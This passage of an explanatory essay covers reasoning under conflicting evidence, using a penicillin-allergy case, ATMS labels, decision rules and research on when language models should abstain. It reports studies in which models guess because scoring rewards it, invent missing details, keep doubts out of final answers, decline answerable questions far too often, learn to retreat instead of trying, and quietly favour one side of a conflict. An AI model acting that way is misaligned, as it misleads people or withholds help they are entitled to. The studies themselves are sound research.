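In de Kleer's example, the label of "x + y = 1" contains the environments {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and the label of "x = 1" contains {A, C} and {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood. The problem solver infers "y = 0" from the two equations. Merging each environment of the first equation with each environment of the second gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The second set is dropped because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first, so the label of "y = 0" is {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

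The labels make it quick to switch between versions. To find out whether a statement holds under a set of assumptions, the ATMS checks whether that set contains one of the environments in the statement's label, so it doesn't have to repeat any reasoning.

De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption in these programs is that a certain component works. If predictions based on several assumptions contradict a measurement, those assumptions form a nogood, and at least one of the components must be faulty.

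### The labels for the patient's file

For the allergy case, the labels are:

| Statement | What it follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 summary is right. | The letter is right. | {L} |
| The patient is allergic. | The letter is right, or the summary is right. | {L} |
| The patient is not allergic. | The test is right. | {T} |
| Avoid penicillin. | The patient is allergic. | {L} |
| Penicillin is safe. | The patient is not allergic. | {T} |
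| The file contains an error. | The patient is allergic (so the test is wrong), or is not allergic (so the letter is wrong). | {L}, {T} |
| The blood group is O. | A laboratory report that nobody disputes | { } |

The problem solver also reports that "allergic" and "not allergic" contradict each other, so merging {L} with {T} produces the nogood {L, T}. The blood group's label contains the empty environment, so the blood group depends on none of the disputed assumptions. The file contains an error whichever document is right, so the hospital can act on that conclusion immediately. The copied summary adds no support for the allergy, because both derivations of the allergy depend on L.

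However, the patient may have lost the allergy since 2009, in which case both the letter and the test would be right. {L, T} is a nogood, so the conclusion "the allergy has faded" would have no environments in its label. The ATMS would rule out a real possibility because the problem solver gave it too strict a rule.

A third assumption, U, solves this problem. It means that the patient's allergy status has not changed since 2009. The letter alone now shows only that the patient was allergic in 2009, and an allergy today requires both L and U. The nogood becomes {L, T, U}, which leaves three versions:

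| Version | In 2009 | Today | Penicillin today |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, U}: the letter is right and nothing has changed | Allergic | Allergic | Avoid |
| {T, U}: the test is right and nothing has changed | Not allergic | Not allergic | Safe |
| {L, T}: both are right and the allergy has faded | Allergic | Not allergic | Safe |

"The file contains an error" no longer holds in every version, because the letter and the test are both right in the third. But "penicillin is safe" still has the label {T}, so the doctor only needs to find out whether the test is right, not whether the allergy faded or never existed.

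The same weakness affects newer systems. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) uses an ATMS to combine the findings of language models that diagnose faults from monitoring data. The models exchange inferences that a program can check, along with any nogoods they find, instead of debating freely. This is guaranteed to remove contradictions and keep valid conclusions only if the rules and the list of incompatible observations describe the monitored system accurately.

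### Limiting the number of versions

Each assumption can be in or out of an environment, so *n* assumptions allow up to 2^*n* environments. Three assumptions give 8 and twenty give 1,048,576. A nogood with *k* members rules out 2^(*n* − *k*) environments, so with twenty assumptions, one with two members rules out 262,144, or a quarter.

An ATMS stores only the smallest environments that support a statement or cause a contradiction, instead of building them all. De Kleer considered the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most contradictions already appear in small sets of assumptions.

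Labels can still become very long. If a conclusion needs ten facts and each fact has two independent supports, its label may contain 1,024 environments. DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, call this label explosion. Their program can replace a long label with a single new assumption. It stores the original environments separately to answer later questions.

The new version of the ATMS was tested on a program that analyses physical systems. For a mechanical linkage, the standard ATMS built 4,270 of the almost 17 million environments that its 24 assumptions allow. The new version built 810 and cut the running time from 480 seconds to 244. On a smaller problem about liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5. However, the new version may take slightly longer to answer questions.

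A system can also limit its work by focusing on the assumptions that matter for the current task and drawing a conclusion only when those assumptions support all its premises. To choose an antibiotic, it would consider a dispute about the patient's allergy but not one about the patient's address. If no two of ten disputes affect the same decision, the system can examine each separately and compare 20 versions instead of 1,024. But too narrow a focus could miss a relevant dispute, such as one about the patient's kidneys that might affect the dose of the alternative drug.

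### Choosing without settling the facts

The versions of the patient's file differ on whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, but the doctor may still be able to choose a drug. Suppose the doctor rates the harm from each drug on a single scale. If the patient is allergic, penicillin rates 100 and the alternative drug rates 0. If not, penicillin rates 0 and the alternative rates 5, because the alternative works less well.

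The regret of a choice is its cost minus the cost of the best choice in the same version of the facts. The best choice costs 0 in both versions here, so each regret equals the cost:

| Drug | Regret if allergic | Regret if not allergic | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alternative | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the doctor picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is the alternative drug. This doesn't require deciding whether the patient is allergic. If the alternative worked as well as penicillin, its regret would be 0 in both versions, and the doctor would not need to compare regrets.

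This rule ignores probabilities, which can make it too cautious. If *p* is the probability of an allergy, penicillin has an expected cost of 100*p* and the alternative 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 5/105, or about 4.8%. Below that, penicillin is better on average. The earlier sections gave three estimates of this probability, each with different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance of an allergy | Expected cost of penicillin | Expected cost of the alternative |
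|---|---|---|---|
| Half of such patients are allergic, and allergies don't fade | 11% | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Half are allergic, and half of allergies fade within 14 years | 3% | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| One in ten is allergic, and allergies don't fade | 1% | 1.3 | 4.9 |

The objection matters here because the regret rule chooses the alternative in all three rows, but penicillin has the lower expected cost in two of them.

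The best defence of the rule is that the probabilities may be in dispute. These three estimates fall on both sides of 4.8%, and the doctor may not know which assumptions are right. Wrongly choosing the alternative is also the smaller mistake. It adds an expected loss of 3.6 if the chance of an allergy is 1%, while wrongly choosing penicillin adds 6.5 if the chance is 11%. The alternative is therefore a reasonable choice until the doctor has better figures. If every credible estimate were below 4.8%, it would be better to prescribe penicillin, because its expected loss would be lower.

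Probabilities also matter when the system decides which versions to include. Suppose it adds the remote possibility that the patient tolerates penicillin but has an unknown, severe allergy to the alternative drug, with the harm scored at 100. Both drugs then have a greatest regret of 100, so the rule produces a tie. A system that uses the rule needs at least a rough idea of which versions are too unlikely to consider.

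The losses from a cautious choice can also add up if the doctor has to repeat it. Using the alternative in a patient who isn't allergic means a loss of 5 for each infection, so another test becomes more worthwhile the more infections the doctor expects to treat.

### Reasoning from premises that a model takes to be false

A hospital might ask a language model to work through each version of the file. The model would have to reason from the stated assumptions, even if it took some of them to be false. Bonagiri's master's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), describes CounterLogic, a benchmark for this skill. It has 1,800 questions, 200 for each of nine forms of inference. Half the arguments are valid, and half the conclusions match common knowledge. The models are instructed to judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

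A later paper on the benchmark, *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of how knowledge interferes with logic. The premises are that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but when asked whether any such cars exist, a small DeepSeek model answered no. The model answered yes when the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which kept the logic the same but made the conclusion true in the real world.

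Bonagiri reports that, on an older set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises), 11 models were on average 27 percentage points less accurate when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge (69%, compared with 96%). On CounterLogic, the gap was only 3 points (85% and 88%). Joishy and colleagues found an average gap of 14 points across six sets of questions (58% and 72%). This average is less reliable than the results for the syllogisms and CounterLogic, because in the other four sets the models judged which conclusions were believable. The questions with believable and unbelievable conclusions may therefore have differed in difficulty too.

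The gap also depended on the form of inference. It was small for "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", but about 32 points for disjunctive syllogism (reasoning by elimination). This is a concern for what-if analysis, which rules out versions of the facts by elimination. Adding steps to an argument did not widen the gap.

The researchers reduced the gap by asking two questions in the same conversation, first whether the conclusion is factually correct and then whether it follows from the premises, whether or not those are true. The method, called Self-Segregate in the thesis and Flag & Reason in the later paper, reduced the gap from 27 points to 11 on the thesis's syllogisms and from 14 to 7 across the later paper's six sets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers put both questions in a single prompt.

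The method doesn't help every model. This table gives the percentage of valid syllogisms that six of the models correctly accepted in the later paper:

| Model | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion, with the extra question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 49 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 43 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 92 | 76 |
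| o3-mini | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99 | 98 | 96 |

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the extra question. The last two models, which reason at length before answering, had almost no gap to begin with. All 11 models are now old, so newer reasoning models may also do well on such short arguments.

### Results from 2026

Related biases persist in some newer models. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models keep an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 pairings of model and reasoning type. The bias was usually stronger for rules with exceptions than for properties that members of a group inherit. Extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, which fits the earlier results for reasoning models.

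A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, tested whether systems could judge arguments without being swayed by the content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

The content effect measures how much a conclusion's believability influences the system's judgements. A content effect of 0 leaves the accuracy unchanged, and a content effect of 1 lowers the score by 41%.

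Some entrants moved the logic from the language model to a separate program. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a parser translates each sentence into a logical formula, and a program called a theorem prover checks whether the argument is valid. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces each argument to its bare logical form and then applies fixed rules, which greatly reduced the content effect. Like an ATMS, these programs do the logic without using the meanings of the words, so a conclusion's believability can't influence that step. Both systems can still make mistakes when they translate the text.

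Answers to open-ended questions are harder to check. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) points out that a long answer to a hypothetical question can sound plausible while it drifts from the premise, skips steps or reverses cause and effect. A test that grades only the final answer can miss these errors.

A language model has no trained belief about this patient, so it may have less trouble assuming the allergy than that cats are dogs. But if it has just concluded that the test is more reliable than the letter, it might carry that view into the version where the letter is right. A cautious design would use a separate conversation for each version, have the model list its inferences in each, and leave the comparison to a program like an ATMS. This should reduce interference between the versions, but the studies above didn't test it on medical records.

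## Suspending judgement and seeking more evidence

The doctor in the previous section had to choose between two drugs. Often a third option is to put off the choice and look for better evidence. Waiting prevents some mistakes, but the patient may get sicker in the meantime, and a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything is useless.

### No evidence and conflicting evidence

A system can be unsure because it has no evidence or because its evidence conflicts. Belnap's logic labels the first case "neither" and the second "both", but a single probability can hide the difference. Suppose one patient has never had an allergy test, and another has had two that are each right 95% of the time and gave opposite results. If the probability of an allergy was 50% for each patient beforehand, it is still 50% for both.

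Missing evidence and conflicting evidence call for different next steps. A patient who has never been tested for an allergy needs a test. If a patient has two conflicting results, one of them is wrong, unless the allergy faded between the tests, so somebody can look for the mistake, for example by checking whether the laboratory mixed up two samples. Similarly, a RAG system whose documents don't mention the subject should search elsewhere or ask the user. If its documents disagree, finding more pages that repeat either claim won't help, so it should look for the original source of each claim or a published correction.

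### Incoherence as a reason to suspend

Some philosophers hold that only evidence about a question can give someone an epistemic reason, as opposed to a practical one, to suspend judgement on it. Schmidt (2023), in *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, disagrees. In one of her examples, Miss Marple tells Hercule Poirot that the evidence points to the vicar as the murderer, and he believes her. He then examines the scene himself and concludes that the vicar is innocent. The argument runs as follows:

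1. Both of Poirot's views have good support, one from Marple's expertise and the other from his own.
2. It is irrational to hold both, and the clash doesn't show which one is at fault.
3. He therefore has a reason to reopen both questions, which means suspending judgement on both.
4. The clash is a fact about his beliefs. It doesn't make the vicar's guilt more or less likely.
5. So a reason to suspend judgement need not be evidence about the question.

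An opponent could reply that the clash is evidence of bad reasoning. Schmidt compares this to a pilot who learns that she is probably short of oxygen and so can't trust her own fuel calculation. Poirot's case is different, because he reasons well and the clash comes from misleading testimony. This distinction is harder to draw for language models, which often misread documents, so a contradiction among a model's conclusions is usually some evidence of an error. Either way, the model has a reason to check both conclusions.

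The fourth step has a practical use. The 11% chance of an allergy already accounts for both the letter and the test, so a program that changed it again because the two disagree would count them twice. The disagreement is a reason to recheck those two documents, but not the patient's blood group.

Schmidt allows an exception when the faulty belief is obvious. Someone who notices that they believe both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 can drop the second. In other cases, reconsidering the beliefs doesn't resolve the conflict. A lottery player has excellent grounds to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that some ticket will win. Schmidt concludes that the player should keep suspending judgement about all of them. A system that stores probabilities can avoid the conflict more easily, by giving each ticket a tiny chance of winning and never concluding that it will lose.

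### Chow's rule

Schmidt's argument doesn't settle how sure a system must be before it answers. C. K. Chow published a rule for this in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs *d*. If the system's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. This is no more than *d* when

*p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

For example, if the penalty for abstaining, *d*, is 0.2, the system should answer when it is at least 80% sure. On a yes-or-no question, it should answer yes if the probability of yes is at least 80%, answer no if it is at most 20%, and otherwise abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which of these ranges the probability is in. If *d* is 0.5 or more, the system never needs to abstain on a yes-or-no question, because one of the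 two answers is always at least 50% likely.

One of the two mistakes about the patient is worse than the other. Let *q* be the probability of an allergy, *a* the harm from wrongly treating the patient as not allergic, and *b* the harm from wrongly treating the patient as allergic.

- Acting on "not allergic" has an expected cost of *qa*, which is at most *d* when *q* ≤ *d*/*a*.
- Acting on "allergic" has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*b*, which is at most *d* when *q* ≥ 1 − *d*/*b*.
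- Between these two limits, the system should abstain.

In the regret table, the harm scores were 100 for penicillin in an allergic patient and 5 for the alternative drug in a patient who isn't allergic. If waiting has a harm score of 3, it is the best option when the probability of an allergy is between 3% and 40%. This patient's probability is 11%, so the system should wait. The two limits meet when the harm score for waiting, *d*, equals *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores for the two drug errors. Here that is about 4.8, and waiting is never the best option if its score is higher.

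The harm from waiting also depends on the patient, and the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets it vary from case to case. The harm may even depend on the unknown answer, for instance if delay is worse for allergic patients. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for both limits in that situation.

### What more evidence is worth

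Suppose the hospital can do a decisive test, one that is never wrong. Afterwards the doctor can give the better drug at no further cost, so the only cost is the wait:

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin now | 0.109 × 100 | 10.9 |
| Give the alternative now | 0.891 × 5 | 4.5 |
| Wait for the test, then choose | 3 + 0 | 3 |

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice without it, minus the expected loss with it. Here that is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, so the test is worth doing if it adds a loss of less than 4.5. If the infection is so severe that waiting adds a loss of 20, the system should recommend the alternative drug immediately.

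With the previous section's lower estimates of 3% and 1%, giving penicillin straight away would lead to a slightly smaller loss than waiting. But waiting would then add at most 1.7 to the loss, while giving penicillin straight away would add 7.9 if the 11% estimate is right, so waiting is still reasonable.

Few tests are decisive. Suppose the hospital can only repeat the 2023 test, using new materials so that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The repeat is also right 95% of the time.

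- There is a 15% chance that it reports an allergy. The two tests then cancel out, the chance of an allergy returns to the letter's 70%, and the alternative has an expected cost of 1.5.
- Otherwise the chance of an allergy falls to 0.6%, and penicillin has an expected cost of 0.6.

The average is about 0.8, so this test is worth 4.5 − 0.8 = 3.7.

Evidence that can't change the decision isn't worth seeking. Suppose the patient's memory of the allergy is right 60% of the time. If the patient denies having one, the chance of an allergy falls to 7.6%. Penicillin is the better choice only below 4.8%, so the doctor would give the alternative whatever the patient said. By the same arithmetic, an independent source has to be right more than about 71% of the time to be worth consulting.

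A system should ask the user when the user probably knows the missing fact and can easily supply it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The system can't find that weight by searching. "What happened when you took penicillin?" is a better question for the patient than "Are you allergic?", because the patient may answer the second by only repeating what the doctor said in 2009.

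Searching again makes sense when a document that could change the decision probably exists, but further searches can lead a model to answer when it shouldn't. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about things added to the video game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents they could search. The right response was to acknowledge not knowing. Without documents, models did this for 17.1% of the questions on average, and after one search they did it for 56.4%. When they could request up to two more searches, the figure fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on 700 answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained from a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra text or the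 new searches caused the drop, but in either case a model shouldn't answer just because it has found a near match.

Handing a decision to a person is better when a mistake would be serious and that person has evidence or authority that the system lacks. A doctor, for example, can order a test, and the patient may have a view on how much risk to accept. The system may also need to undo some of its own actions before handing over. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts restoring a database to its earlier state as a safe way to give up.

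### Coverage, error rate and calibration

Researchers describe a system that can abstain with two figures. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Either figure alone can mislead, as an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
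| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Right answers, as a share of those given | 99% | 90% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes and model B gives more correct answers, but neither fact shows which is better at deciding when to abstain. Model B might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore measures both models' error rates on the questions they answer (risk) when they answer the same share of questions (coverage).

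*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. The realistic aim is calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right only 85% of the time will give those answers, at an expected penalty of 0.15 each, even though abstaining would have a lower penalty.

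Developers can correct this by comparing a model's confidence with its results on questions with known answers, then converting each confidence score into the success rate observed at that score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used 500 such questions. But calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

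### Why scoring can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the average score whenever the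 search finds nothing useful.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

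This argument shows what a model would gain by guessing, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from scoring. AbstentionBench gives some evidence on that.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones, and covers six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
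- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models and counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if it answered part of the question.

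Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

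The Tülu 3 models, which were released at several stages of training, help explain this. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, when the models learned from example answers and people's preferences. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded the models when a program confirmed that their answers were correct. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

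All of these models are now old, and the language model that graded their responses was right on only 88% of a sample checked by people. In newer models, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on whether documents are available. Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. Without documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models and increased it in none. With documents, the effect varied. When models stopped abstaining, they mostly denied that the thing in question existed. Qwen3 32B, for example, stated that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so gave no protection, although it had been in Minecraft since 2025.

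None of AbstentionBench's six scenarios involves sources that contradict each other, so the benchmark mainly tests whether models notice missing or outdated evidence. A model could do well on it and still choose too quickly between conflicting information in the patient's file.

### Training models to abstain

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails when a model is trained to abstain using the obvious reward, which is 1 point for success, 0 for an error and something in between, *c*, for abstaining. In a maze where the model could look for the exit or retreat to a safe square, it learned to always retreat when *c* was 0.3 or more. Each training step is based on the model's own attempts, so once it almost never looks for the exit, it has almost no successes to learn from.

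Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the program always has a strong incentive to keep trying. This also means that the formula doesn't quite match Chow's rule. Suppose a model's attempts at a question succeed with probability *q*, and it can't tell the good attempts from the bad. If *q* is less than *c*, the model should always abstain under Chow's rule, but this formula is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, that is 40%.

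Arora and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with prompts that specified different degrees of caution. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt reduced the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model also became better at abstaining on AbstentionBench, although it had trained only on mathematics.

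*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) reports that reasoning models usually identify missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carry on anyway. It introduces a reward that subtracts points for the share of the reasoning that comes after that moment. If a model first identifies the missing information in sentence 10 of 40, that share is 75%. In four small models, this reward raised the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Penalising length alone lowered accuracy by 9 points.

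Zhang and colleagues question whether a model needs to learn to abstain, since a separate program can withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. To compare the two approaches, they separated two effects of training: choosing better when to abstain and answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then has to abstain on 20. If 15 of those 20 would have been wrong, 25 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong, a risk of 31%. If training has also corrected five of those 80 answers, the risk falls to 25%, but this further drop has nothing to do with abstaining.

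TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, had a lower risk than a threshold on the untrained model, almost entirely because its answers were better. It was about as good at choosing which questions to decline as a threshold based on how much several sampled answers agreed in meaning. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold.

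The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. When a small classifier calculated confidence from the model's internal state, the risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. This advantage came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. A threshold is also easy to adjust. A hospital needs a different setting when the penalty for waiting is 3 than when it is 20, but retraining TruthRL with different rewards usually changed its coverage by less than 5 points.

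Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in mathematics, where GracefulRL did better than a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Neither team tested the other's method. Stated confidence may be a weaker signal than a classifier's output, and recalling facts is a different task from solving problems. In work with many steps, such as editing files, a threshold on the final answer also comes too late to prevent damage from earlier steps.

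Terven and colleagues' results support using a separate check, at least for factual questions. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the first copy's answers were right. Using this check instead of the original model's calibrated confidence raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement. But on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the check scored worse than abstaining from every question. The researchers had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, so a hospital should calibrate such a check on its own records.

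### Abstaining too often

Abstaining unnecessarily also does harm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 1% chance of a penicillin allergy. Making them all wait for a decisive test would do 300 units of harm in total, while giving them all penicillin would do an expected 100.

Models trained to abstain can also decline too many questions they should answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small Qwen model trained to decline questions its documents don't answer. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained for abstention showed the same trade-off. Other models already offered similar combinations of caution and helpfulness, so the training had made these models more cautious without making them much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable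 ones.

A test that counts only errors can't detect when a model gives up too often. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. Avoiding the mines without finishing the puzzle counted as giving up safely. With ordinary reinforcement learning and a reward of 0.5 for giving up safely, the model never hit a mine but never finished a puzzle. With GracefulRL and the same reward, it hit a mine in 6.0% of games and finished 77.4% of them.

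## Reporting a disagreement and acting on it

When its sources disagree, an AI system can give its best answer and also report the disagreement. Reporting it helps only if the system makes clear which side has the better evidence and takes the disagreement into account in its own advice, and language models often fail at both.

### What a good report contains

A useful report gives the rival claims, the source and date of each, which claim has better support and why, and what would settle the matter. If the doctor asks whether the patient can have penicillin, a good answer would be:

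> I recommend not giving penicillin yet, because the patient's records conflict about an allergy. A doctor's letter from 2009 lists one, but an allergy test in 2023 found none. The 2015 hospital summary also lists it, but its author copied the letter. The test is better evidence, because tests like it are right 95% of the time and letters like this one are right 70% of the time. If half of such patients are allergic and allergies don't fade, the chance of an allergy is about 11%. A second negative test would bring it below 1%. If treatment can't wait for that test, I recommend the alternative drug.

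The answer starts with the action because a busy doctor may read only the first sentence. It also gives the assumptions behind the 11%, so a doctor who knows that allergies often fade can correct the figure. Bad answers go wrong in several ways:

| Bad answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The patient is not allergic to penicillin." | This is probably true, but it hides an 11% risk of serious harm. |
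| "The patient has a documented penicillin allergy." | It gives the weaker claim and leaves out the test. |
| "Some records list an allergy and others do not. Please consult a medical professional." | It treats the two sides as equal, and the reader is a medical professional. |
| "The records disagree about an allergy. However, penicillin is a suitable choice." | It mentions the disagreement and then ignores it. |

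A program that checks thousands of files also has to show doctors the most dangerous disagreements first. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a program that compares what patients say with their records. It rates the significance of each discrepancy as low, medium or high and adds a yes-or-no flag for immediate danger. It gives less weight to old medication lists but treats allergy entries as authoritative whatever their age. This protects patients whose allergies everyone has forgotten, but it would give the 2009 letter more authority than 70% reliability justifies. Such a rule is safer for deciding which entries a doctor must look at than for deciding which are right.

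### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled question as a debate between two equal sides. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues looked for it in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

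Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice* reports that when researchers asked for options better than chemotherapy, the chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets. A question like this assumes that better options exist, which invites false balance. A better answer would correct that assumption before discussing any of the therapies.

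Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Daily Sabah reports that each chatbot was asked 25 closed questions, so about 32% of the answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones.

The 49.6% also includes inaccurate or incomplete answers, so it is not the rate of false balance. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, which may have overstated the problem, as BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges. The chatbots are also old now. In a 2026 test of newer ones, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury, but none of those answers came from ChatGPT 5.5.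 That topic probably attracts less misinformation than cancer cures, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

False balance may not be the usual failure in other settings. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models resort to it when a user doubts settled science. This was not the models' main failure, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

### Needless hedging

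A system can also err by reporting disagreements that don't matter. The grading rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* count a conflict as substantive only if sources contradict each other on a central fact, give significantly different figures or take opposite positions. The rules also penalise the opposite mistake of blending conflicting sources into one unqualified conclusion.

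For most purposes, a system should mention a disagreement that could change what the reader believes or does. If nobody disputes a patient's blood group, for example, a warning that "records may contain errors" would add nothing and might get doctors into the habit of skipping warnings.

Too much caution about penicillin can harm patients. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) cites research showing that recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate. Patients with a recorded allergy get more infections with *C. difficile* and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, partly because doctors give them drugs that kill a wider range of bacteria. A report that lists the allergy as "possible" for years, without recommending a test, would prolong that risk.

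### Silent choices between two documents

Models often don't mention a conflict that they can identify when asked. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but when they carried out tasks in those roles, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses and hinted at it in another 36%. Even among responses that looked like compromises, 35% favoured one side.

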